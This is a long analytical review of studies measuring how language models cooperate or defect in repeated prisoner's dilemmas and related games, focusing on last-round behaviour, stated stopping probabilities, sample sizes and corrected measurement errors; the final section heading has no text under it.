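*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects a study that the two researchers released earlier the same year. They had collected 1,855 games of five types from seven models, including 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The players could exchange messages before each move.

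The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper said that the prisoner's dilemmas lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15, and that the players knew the upper limit. In theory, a known limit is enough for backward induction, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the models' cooperation with the prediction that both players always defect. But every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt had shown only the current round number. They withdrew the comparison because the models had not been told of a last round from which to reason backward. The prompts for a bluffing game in the same study did state the total number of rounds.

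The raw answers revealed a second error. The program limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often reached this limit before it gave a move. The program recorded the resulting empty answer as a defection in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves.

| Rounds | Empty answers | Cooperation as first recorded | Cooperation among non-empty answers |
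|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5.1% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 9.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 12.6% | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 14.5% | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| 9–10 | 14.9% | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 15.1% | 76.0% | 89.5% |

Most of the gradual decline in Kimi K2's recorded cooperation came from a rise in empty answers, which were counted as defections. The empty answers perhaps became more common because a longer history gave the model more to reason about. The first version had credited the model with "strategic defection timing". Among the answers the program received, cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 to the end. The small remaining decline may also be partly an artefact, because the other models received Kimi K2's false defections as real moves and could retaliate.

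In the corrected data, models that did not know when the game would end kept cooperating for 15 rounds. The experiment included no games with a known end, so the data can't show how the same models would have reacted to one. Affonso reduced the risk of empty answers by allowing 4,096 tokens for ordinary models and 16,384 for reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable, and Affonso excluded the matches that contained them instead of filling in a move.

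### Small samples and repeated answers

Each player makes only one final move per match, so the number of matches matters more than the number of decisions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* has 200,000 decisions but only ten matches for each combination of model, language, payoff scale and pair of personas (short instructions such as "You are selfish"). *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* has 30 runs per condition. Affonso ran the most advanced models only once against each opponent in each game. The averages for those models combine 56 to 90 matches from ten games, several of which are not prisoner's dilemmas.

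If 15 of 30 independent players cooperate in the last round, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. The margin for the difference between a known-end and a hidden-end condition, with 30 players each, is about 25 points. If none of ten players cooperates, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun use a cautious formula to work out how many games they would need to compare win rates, and it applies equally to cooperation rates. To be within ε of the true rate with 95% probability, the number of independent matches n should satisfy

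n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²).

Accuracy to within 10 percentage points requires 185 matches, but the study itself had 10 to 18 matches of each game for each pair of models.

More repetitions do not always help, because a model may give nearly the same answer every time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most probable one. Akata and colleagues used temperature 0, at which the program always picks the most probable token. At that setting, a model that assigns cooperation a 51% probability will cooperate in every repetition, and a small change in wording could make it defect in every one. A hundred such matches against the same fixed strategy contain little more information than one. Fontana and colleagues repeated each game 100 times at temperature 0.7, while Affonso and Pechon-Elkins and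 Chun used 1.0. Even at 1.0, a model that assigns 99% to one move will rarely make the other, so varying the wording can be more informative than repeating the game more times.

### Games the model has read about

Models have very likely been trained on many textbooks and articles that discuss the prisoner's dilemma. A model that defects in round 10 may have worked out that its opponent can no longer retaliate, or it may be repeating the standard conclusion about a game it recognises. A model that cooperates may likewise be repeating popular accounts of the success of tit-for-tat. The difference matters more if we want to know whether the model can reason about the end of an unfamiliar game than if we only want to predict how it will play this one.

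Neutral labels remove only the most obvious clue that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also well known. Pechon-Elkins and Chun argue that memorisation does not help in their games because a program generates new conditions for each game. This argument is more convincing for their word and bluffing games, where the words or hidden values change, than for a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs.

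Changing the payoffs is a better safeguard, but it can change the game in unintended ways. Affonso's "harsh" version gives 7 points for defecting on a cooperator. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation, so a defection may be part of a cooperative arrangement. To rule out gains from taking turns, researchers usually require that the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs add up to less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of the repeated game.

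A better test would keep the game looking familiar but change the payoffs so that the usual answer is wrong. If defecting on a cooperator paid 2 points instead of 5, a selfish model that expected its partner to cooperate in round 10 should cooperate too. A model that defected anyway would probably be repeating the textbook answer rather than responding to the payoffs.

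## What models do in the last round of a two-player game

Language models play the last of ten announced rounds very differently. In the experiments below, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro defected in that round every time. GPT-4, GPT-4o and most of Anthropic's larger Claude models kept treating their partners as they had before. A few models had been defecting since round 1, so the last round changed little for them.

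### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Akata and colleagues first released their study in 2023 with three OpenAI models. By the time *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2025, they had added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They told each model in the prompt that it would play ten rounds with the same player, and gave the number of the current round. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. Every model played the other models, a copy of itself and three fixed-strategy opponents.

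Akata and colleagues report each player's total score and defection rate for every pairing, which is enough to work out some of the last-round moves. GPT-4 never defected against the program that always cooperates, Llama 2, the older OpenAI model text-davinci-002, or a copy of itself. It scored 80 points in each of these games, 8 per round for ten rounds, so it must have cooperated in round 10. Defecting in that round would have raised its total to 82.

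GPT-4 was usually unforgiving once an opponent had defected. Against the program that defects only in round 1, it cooperated once and then defected in all nine remaining rounds, scoring 10 points in each. Its defection in round 10 therefore had nothing to do with the game ending. GPT-4 was slightly more patient with Claude 2. In one of their games it defected in 70% of rounds and scored 43 points, so it must have cooperated in two rounds in which Claude 2 defected.

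The other models used simpler strategies. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round, even against the program that always defects, so they scored no points in that game. Claude 2 defected in 80% or 90% of rounds against every opponent.

The remaining model, text-davinci-003, defected in exactly one round when it played its own copy, and this was almost certainly not end-game defection. GPT-4, which never defected first, defected in eight of its ten rounds against text-davinci-003, so text-davinci-003 must have defected by round 2 of that game. At temperature 0, the same prompt normally produces the same answer, and the prompts in the two games were identical until somebody defected. The one defection against the copy must therefore also have come by round 2.

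In their discussion, Akata and colleagues mention further experiments in which GPT-4 did not adjust its behaviour in the last round either. It could pick the more profitable move when the prompt spelled out what the opponent would do: told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Perhaps it did not apply the same logic to round 10 because it had to answer with a single token, without writing anything down first. Or it may have had no tendency to exploit a partner who had cooperated for nine rounds. We can't tell from these games which explanation is right, and because of the temperature setting, each pairing amounts to little more than one observation.

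### Five models and two missing words

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. In their main experiment, they told each model the outcome of one earlier round and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. After mutual cooperation, all five models cooperated every time. When the partner had defected on them, Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 and the other four never did.

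For the ten-round games, Pal and colleagues paired the models in all 15 possible ways, including each model with its own copy. One version of the prompt said "The interaction lasts at least 10 rounds". The other left out the words "at least". (The paper describes this version as specifying exactly ten rounds, but the word "exactly" does not appear in the prompt.)

When the wording included "at least", every model cooperated in every round. Without those words, GPT-5 defected only in round 10, in all five of its games, while the other four models still cooperated throughout. GPT-5 therefore beat each of the other models by 32 points to 27 and drew with its copy at 28. All the other games ended 30 to 30.

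These results are much better evidence about the effect of the end than the GPT-4 results. Nobody had defected before round 10, so GPT-5 had nothing to retaliate against, and the conditional final-round rate is the same as the simple average. Counting both copies in self-play, 0 of 6 GPT-5 players cooperated in the last round, while 24 of 24 players from the other models did. The version with "at least" also makes it unlikely that GPT-5 defected in round 10 just because the record of play had grown long.

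The 15 games are less varied than they sound, though. The prompt refers to the opponent only as "another agent", and all the games had the same history up to round 10, so GPT-5 received the same final prompt in all five of its games. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic. The games therefore show how each model responds to one prompt, but not how often it would defect at the end if that prompt were reworded in reasonable ways.

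The models also differed in how much they could reason before answering. All five had to answer with a single letter, but a reasoning model can first work through the problem in hidden text. The table of settings lists "reasoning effort: high" for GPT-5 and no reasoning setting for the others. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have no hidden reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 has it as an option, but nothing in the table indicates that the researchers turned it on.

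GPT-5 defected, but Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in round 10 even though it reasons before answering by default, so hidden reasoning does not seem to be sufficient for defection. It may still be necessary when the visible answer is one letter. Running GPT-5 with its reasoning effort turned down would be a simple way to check this.

Pal and colleagues call the other models' cooperation a failure to exploit the opponent, but it is a failure only for a player whose goal is to get as many points as possible. The prompt defines the final reward as the total number of points, and a general instruction tells the model to "Follow specified goals", but neither tells it to maximize its points.

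### Twenty-five models

Affonso tests far more models but has less control over what happens before the last round. The prompt for each round included the announced total of ten, in the form "This is round 1 of 10". Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and fixed-strategy opponents, with five matches per combination. Nine more advanced models played only fixed-strategy opponents, with one match per combination.

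Affonso sorts the resulting curves into three types, with these cut-offs:

- Terminal-value cooperation: more than 50% cooperation in round 10.
- Strategic exploitation: more than 50% in round 9 and less than 10% in round 10.
- Unconditional defection: less than 20% in every round.

The table applies the cut-offs to the nine models for which the paper prints round-by-round figures.

| Model | Matches | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Type by the cut-offs |
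|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | Terminal-value cooperation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | Terminal-value cooperation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | Terminal-value cooperation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | Strategic exploitation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | None |
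| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | None |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | Unconditional defection |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | Unconditional defection |

Three of the nine models fit no type. GPT-4.1 would be classed as strategic exploitation if its cooperation rate in round 9 were 3 points higher, and its drop of about 46 points is the second largest in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls outside that type because it cooperated less from the start. Both stopped cooperating in the last round about as completely as Gemini 3 Pro did, so the size of the drop describes their behaviour better than the type does.

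The percentages cover other games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's headline cooperation rate for Opus 4.6, 71.5%, is given for the prisoner's dilemma, but according to the supplement it is an average over ten cooperation games. These include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a commons dilemma, in which each player takes up to 50 units from a shared stock and everybody gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. A selfish player who expects a single opponent to take 35 units should also take 35 in any round, including the last, so it isn't obvious that such a player would "defect" at the end of that game.

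This probably affects the advanced models only moderately. If the experiment ran as described, each of them played against 13 fixed strategies in each of the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. That makes 52 matches, which is most of the 72 that Opus 4.6 played.

Affonso's supplement lists between 7 and 20 matches per model for the end-game analysis, but the other tables imply many more. Opus 4.6's 56.9% is 41 out of 72, and the match counts for all 25 models add up to 7,668, the total that Affonso gives for this analysis. With 72 matches, the margin of error for Opus 4.6 is about 11 points, so its true rate could be above or below the 50% cut-off.

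The overall trial counts do not agree either. Affonso reports 54,560 trials for the 16 cheaper models, more than the 51,906 in the whole dataset. The model-by-model list adds up to 51,906, with 47,969 for the cheaper models and 3,937 for the advanced ones, so 54,560 may have been the planned number. According to one figure caption, the reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in more than 55% of matches until round 9, which would put its average above 49%, but the supplement lists 39%. These discrepancies cast little doubt on a result as stark as Gemini 3 Pro's zero, but smaller differences deserve some caution until someone recalculates them from the public data.

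### What 57% cooperation in round 10 means

Affonso suggests that the cooperative Claude models treat cooperation as a terminal value, pursuing it for its own sake even when it no longer benefits them. The paper also allows that these models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. But we would expect a model that values cooperation for its own sake, or ignores the end of the game, to keep cooperating, and Opus 4.6 cooperates in only 57% of last rounds.

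Most of the answer is probably retaliation. Over all rounds after the first, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time when its opponent had just cooperated and 4.5% of the time when its opponent had just defected. Suppose it did the same in round 10, and let x be the share of opponents who had cooperated in round 9. Then

92.8x + 4.5(1 − x) = 56.9, or x = 52.4 / 88.3 ≈ 0.59.

So if about 59% of opponents cooperated in round 9, reciprocity alone would produce the 57%, even if the model treated the last round like any other. Affonso does not report the actual share, but 59% is plausible because eight of the 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, or 62%, never defect first. The other five include strategies that always defect or choose at random. The actual share could be somewhat higher, since some of those five will happen to cooperate in round 9, or somewhat lower, since occasional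 defections by Opus 4.6 will have led some of the eight to defect.

The same calculation shows which of the other models changed their behaviour at the end. The last column gives the share of opponents who would have had to cooperate in round 9 for reciprocity alone to explain the result in round 10. The column before it gives the average share who cooperated over rounds 1 to 9.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponents' average cooperation | Cooperation in round 9 needed |
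|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4% | 4.1% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 73% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 71% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% | Impossible |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 52% | Impossible |

For the first three Claude models, the required share of opponents cooperating in round 9 is a little below the average cooperation rate, as expected if some pairs had stopped cooperating by then. Sonnet 4.5's opponents would have had to drop from an average of 71% cooperation to 29% for it to have been merely reciprocating, so it probably defected on many partners who were still cooperating. GPT-4.1's opponents would all have had to defect in round 9. No mix of opponents can explain the behavior of the two Gemini models, which never cooperated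 in round 10.

The classification also depends on the opponents. If only half of Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in round 9, the same behaviour would have produced 49% cooperation in round 10, and the model would no longer count as a terminal-value cooperator. This affects comparisons with the 16 cheaper models, whose opponents included other language models, some of which nearly always defected.

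Reciprocity explains why the figure is 57% and not 100%, but a selfish player would have cooperated with nobody in round 10. Opus 4.6 apparently kept rewarding cooperative partners when it had nothing more to gain from them. It might do so because it values mutual cooperation, or because it copies its partner's last move and ignores the round number. Four of the five models in the experiment by Pal and colleagues behaved the same way. Running Affonso's games with a hidden end would confirm that the known end has no effect, but it would not separate the two explanations, because both predict the same play there.

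Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 72% in round 7 to 56% in round 9, meaning it cooperated in 12 fewer matches. It may have started its end-game defection early in a few of these, or it may have been responding to opponents who had defected. Over the same rounds, Sonnet 4.6's cooperation rate fell by 10 percentage points, while Opus 4.5's hardly changed.

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is easier to interpret, though Affonso's explanation may not be right. The paper links the behaviour to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperative one until few rounds remain. The results fit that model, but to defect in round 10, a player only needs to compare that round's payoffs and know that no other round follows. The curve does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro cooperated earlier in order to exploit its partner later, or cooperated by default and switched to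 defecting when the prompt said it was the last round.

GPT-5 Nano cooperated too rarely for a drop at the end to be noticeable. It cooperated in fewer than 3% of matches in every round, and in only 2.1% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated.

### Why the two 2026 studies differ

Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that both studies tested. It cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' games, including the last, but in only 20% of rounds in Affonso's. Less cooperative opponents can't explain the gap, because in Affonso's games Llama cooperated 14% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after the opponent had defected. Since the model was the same, a gap this large must come mainly from differences between the experiments.

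| | Pal and colleagues | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| Games | One prisoner's dilemma | Ten cooperation games |
| Opponents | The five tested models | Fixed strategies, plus other models for the 16 cheaper ones |
| Labels for the moves | L always means cooperate | Random letter pairs, random order |
| Answer | One letter | Text that includes a choice |
| Temperature | 0, except for GPT-5 | 1.0 |
| Round number in the prompt | Separate from the total | Next to the total |
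| Comparison without a known end | Yes | No |

The move labels may have affected the results of the study by Pal and colleagues. The cooperative move was always L, and the prompt always named it first, so any preference for that letter or position would have looked like cooperation. Such a preference can't fully explain Llama's choices, because it often chose R after its partner had defected.

Affonso's randomisation could have caused the opposite problem. In the supplement's example, "cooperate" might be option J in one round and option F in the next. If the program really changed the meaning of the letters during a match, a model that repeated its previous letter would have switched its move by accident. This could explain Llama's strange tendency to cooperate more after a defection. However, the Claude and Gemini models responded to their opponents very consistently, so they either coped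 with the changes or never faced them.

Whether a model could write out its reasoning may explain part of the difference in the last round. GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning stage, but Affonso's format let it reason in its visible answer, and its cooperation fell to 1.5% in round 10. GPT-4o also has no hidden reasoning stage, but Pal and colleagues required it to answer with a single letter, and it cooperated to the end. Affonso's prompt also gave the current round and the total together, as in "round 10 of 10", so a model could recognise the last round without referring back to the rules. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running GPT-4.1 with both prompts would be an inexpensive way to settle whether the prompt matters.

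*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) offers model size as another explanation. It reports no last-round drop in cooperation among models small enough to run locally, the most capable of which has 32 billion parameters, and suggests that the defection in Affonso's data may require larger models. But size alone is unlikely to produce the drop. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' study, and Opus 4.6, one of the most advanced models in Affonso's experiment, showed no drop either.

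Even models from the same developer can play the last round differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, played under the same prompts against the same kinds of opponents, and cooperated at almost the same rate overall (69% and 71%). But in round 10, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 28 of 87 matches (32%) and Sonnet 4.6 in 53 of 90 (59%).

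## Whether models respond to how the end is described

Many models play differently when the prompt describes the end of the game differently, but the change often doesn't match how many more rounds they can expect. Two Claude models cooperated far more when a die decided the game's length than when the length was fixed, even in games of a single round. Google's Gemini models cooperated less as the stated chance of the game ending rose. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost every time in games that usually ended after one round.

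### Random and fixed lengths

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* gave six models both treatments from Dal Bó's experiment with students. In one, games had a known length of one, two or four rounds. In the other, games ended at random but had the same expected lengths. The prompt closely followed the students' instructions and told the model that it was a UCLA undergraduate and that 200 points were worth a dollar. The models gave a reason before each choice and played in a pool of 24, with four copies of each model.

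The games used the first of Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the other player got 10. With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is 0.54, so selfish players could sustain cooperation at δ = 0.75, but not at 0 or 0.5, or in any of the games with a known end. The table shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over all rounds.

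| Model | Known end, 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | Random end, δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 37.5% | 46.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
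| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The known single round and δ = 0 are the same game described differently, so they give the cleanest comparison. With only one round, the models also have no earlier moves by the partner to respond to. On average, they cooperated in 16% of the known single rounds and 33% of the δ = 0 games. The researchers suggest that wording about the future makes language models in general more cooperative.

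But almost all of the difference comes from the two Claude models. The design implies that each model made 32 single-round decisions in each treatment. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of them when the length was fixed and in all 32 when δ was 0. Claude 3.7 cooperated in 8 when the length was fixed and in 20 when δ was 0. The other four models together cooperated in 11 of 128 decisions when the length was fixed and in 12 of 128 when δ was 0.

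It is hard to say what the Claude models were responding to, because the paper prints the dice instructions only for δ = 0.75, where the match continues until a 4 appears. If the δ = 0 version also described rolling a die after each round, the models may have treated the game as one that could continue. They may also have overlooked that the stated rule always ended the match.

The rates for longer games are less informative because they mix a model's own inclinations with its reactions to its partners. First moves make up about half of all moves at δ = 0.5, but only a quarter at δ = 0.75. A model that starts by cooperating and then retaliates will therefore cooperate less on average in longer games if many of its partners defect. Many partners did defect in this pool, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made up a third of the players. This alone may explain why GPT-4o's rate fell from 48% to 37%.

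Still, no model's cooperation rose by even one percentage point between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, where theory predicts the increase. The researchers contrast this with a rise from 27% to 38% among Dal Bó's student participants, but those figures combine two sets of payoffs, and the models played with only one. With that set alone, the students' cooperation rose from 17% to 36%, so the contrast is sharper than the paper suggests.

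The constant defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is easier to defend. At δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. Grim trigger earns an expected 260 points against another grim-trigger player and 115 against a constant defector, while always defecting earns 205 and 140 against the same opponents. Grim trigger is therefore better only if at least 31% of partners also use it. The models had no information about their partners, so a selfish player could reasonably have expected fewer.

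The fixed-length games may contain some end-game defection, but we can't be sure without round-by-round figures. GPT-4o cooperated 22% of the time when it knew the game would last one round, 38% when it knew there would be two, and 47% when it knew there would be four. If it cooperated in 22% of last rounds, as it did in single-round games, it must have cooperated in 53% of first rounds in the two-round games and 55% of the first three rounds in the four-round games. These similar figures suggest that it cooperated about half the time until the last round, but cooperating more in every round of longer games could produce the same averages.

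*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested models against 240 programs, both in games with a known length of 50 rounds and in games with a 5% chance of ending after each round. Its results section does not report cooperation separately for the two kinds of game, so the paper does not provide a second comparison. Separate figures would have been hard to compare anyway, because the games with random endings lasted only 20 rounds on average.

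### A rising chance that the game ends

Keeping the ending random and changing only its stated probability helps show whether models respond to how much of the game is likely to remain. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model and ten programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every player faced every other player in each of five phases. After each phase, the strategies with the highest average scores gained copies and the weakest lost them.

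The prompt included the chance that the match would end after each round and an instruction to maximize total score. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation if the chance of ending is at most 50%. This table shows results for the newer pair of models at the three ending probabilities that Payne and Alloui-Cros tested. The last four columns give the cooperation rate after each possible outcome of the previous round.

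| Model and stated chance of ending | All rounds | After mutual cooperation | After the partner exploited it | After it exploited the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 76.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
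| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% | – | – |

Gemini's near-total switch to defection at 75% is what theory recommends. The little cooperation that remained came in first rounds. The changes between 10% and 25% are much weaker evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros point out that Gemini became less willing to return to cooperation after its partner had exploited it, but that rate was already low, falling from 3.4% to 1.7%. They ran each tournament once and do not report how many moves these percentages are based on. After mutual defection, however, Gemini became slightly more cooperative. They tested nothing between 25% and 75%, so we can't tell whether Gemini's behaviour would have changed near the 50% threshold.

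GPT-4o mini's overall cooperation rate rose as matches became more likely to end after each round, probably because first rounds make up a larger share of the moves in shorter matches. When the chance of ending is 75%, about three quarters of all moves are first moves, compared with a tenth when the chance is 10%. There is no defection to retaliate against in a first round, so a model that always opens with cooperation and usually retaliates will cooperate more often on average in shorter matches, even if it ignores the stated probability completely.

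The conditional rates fit this explanation. After its partner had exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 15.5%, 18.5% and 16.7% of cases, though the last figure comes from only six cases. Its cooperation rate after it had exploited a partner rose between the 10% and 25% conditions, which averaging over first moves cannot explain. More importantly, it continued to cooperate in the 75% condition. A missing goal cannot explain this, because the prompt told it to maximize its own score.

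The 75% result for GPT-4o mini is based on little data, because the model had disappeared from the tournament by the third phase and made only 194 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that it never defected first, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures, since a cooperation rate of 95.7% implies about eight defections and they count only five retaliations. Either way, it cooperated in most of the rounds where Gemini defected.

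Among the older models, Gemini again responded more than GPT. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's overall cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 96% of the time, but it played only at 10%, so we can't tell how it responds to a shorter future.

The written explanations give some idea of why Gemini switched. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code a 10% sample of them. At a 75% chance of ending, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations referred to the length of the game. In the only one of those 146 cases where Gemini cooperated, it had calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, but the correct figure is 1.33. Four rounds would have been right for a 25% chance of ending, when cooperation can make sense, so the move was consistent with the mistake. This single example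 suggests that the calculation affected the choice.

In one explanation, GPT-4o mini also noted the 75% chance that the match would end but still cooperated, on the grounds that this might build trust if the match continued. This has some logic, but the expected benefit is too small. Even if its partner played grim trigger, cooperating throughout would earn an expected 3 / 0.75 = 4 points from that round on, while defecting would earn 5 + 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 5.3.

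### Stopping probabilities from 1% to 50%

Averages over whole games depend on the opponents. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing the method of their main experiment, in which the model responds to a single described round. They added a sentence saying that the interaction had a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 of ending after each round. According to their supplement, the rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the statement that the interaction was "over several rounds". At a stopping probability of 0.5, that wording might lead a model to expect more rounds than the average of two.

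The table shows some of the responses as the number of times the model cooperated out of 50. The supplement contains two sets of results that disagree for Gemini and GPT-4o, so some cells have two numbers.

| Model and situation | No probability stated | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, first round | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first round | 41 | 49 | 45 or 37 | 30 or 25 | 10 or 23 |
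| GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | 27 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, after mutual defection | 0 | 17 or 41 | 17 or 13 | 30 or 27 | 13 or 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after exploiting its partner | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT-5 responded in the expected direction as the stopping probability rose. In both sets of numbers, Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation but became less forgiving. GPT-4o showed no clear trend.

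Claude played the same way at every stopping probability, defecting only when its partner had just exploited it. Llama also played almost identically at all four probabilities, but it played very differently when the prompt left out the sentence stating the probability. Without that sentence, it often cooperated even after one or both players had defected, which it never did when the prompt stated a 1% chance of stopping.

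None of these stopping probabilities is high enough to rule out cooperation, though 0.5 is exactly at the threshold with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At 0.5, all five models cooperated after mutual cooperation at least 44 times out of 50, which is not necessarily an error. Payne and Alloui-Cros's 75% condition is a harder test because it is above the threshold.

### Why the right reaction can still leave a model exploitable

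Pal and colleagues also checked whether each model's strategy would be in Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself. Gemini and GPT-5, the two models that reacted most sensibly to the stopping probability, failed this test at all four probabilities. Llama passed at all four, although it did not react to the probability.

This can happen with a model that cooperates at first, always defects after its partner exploits it, and cooperates again with probability q after mutual defection. What does a partner gain by defecting in every round?

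The partner gains 2 points over mutual cooperation (5 instead of 3) whenever it exploits the model. It then loses 2 points (1 instead of 3) in every round until the model forgives. With a continuation probability of δ, the expected number of rounds of mutual defection that follow each exploitation is

δ / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

The partner is deterred only if this number is at least 1. That requires

q ≤ 2 − 1/δ.

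A model can therefore forgive often in a long game, but must forgive less as the game gets shorter. The next table compares this limit with how often four of the models cooperated after mutual defection.

| | Stopping probability 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe rate of forgiveness | 99% | 89% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
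| GPT-4o | 34% or 82% | 34% or 26% | 60% or 54% | 26% or 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 became less forgiving at a stopping probability of 0.5, as it should have, but its rate fell only to 64%, while the limit fell to zero. GPT-4o stayed below the limit at the three lower probabilities and exceeded it at 0.5, whichever set of numbers we use. This agrees with Pal and colleagues' own calculations, in which GPT-4o's strategy is an equilibrium at every probability except 0.5. Llama's strategy is close to grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at every stopping probability up to 0.5, so Llama had no need to adjust it.

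Gemini failed for a different reason. It forgave rarely enough at the three lower probabilities, but it sometimes opened with cooperation and sometimes with defection. A player can mix two moves in equilibrium only if both earn exactly the same payoff.

A strategy can fail the test even when a partner gains very little by exploiting it. A partner who always defects against Claude earns an expected 301 points instead of 300 when the stopping probability is 0.01, and 7.3 instead of 6 when it is 0.5. To measure how vulnerable each strategy was, Pal and colleagues generated a million random opponents that respond only to the previous round. At a stopping probability of 0.2, 50% of these opponents did better against Claude than Claude did against itself, compared with 34% for GPT-5 and 0.04% for Gemini. Gemini was therefore very close to equilibrium, even though it failed the test as Claude did.

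Being exploitable also doesn't lower a model's score if no opponent takes advantage of it. Pal and colleagues ran a tournament between the strategies they had inferred for the five models in each of the 15 versions of the experiment without competitive or cooperative instructions. Claude's forgiving strategy won 12 of them.

### A small future and no future

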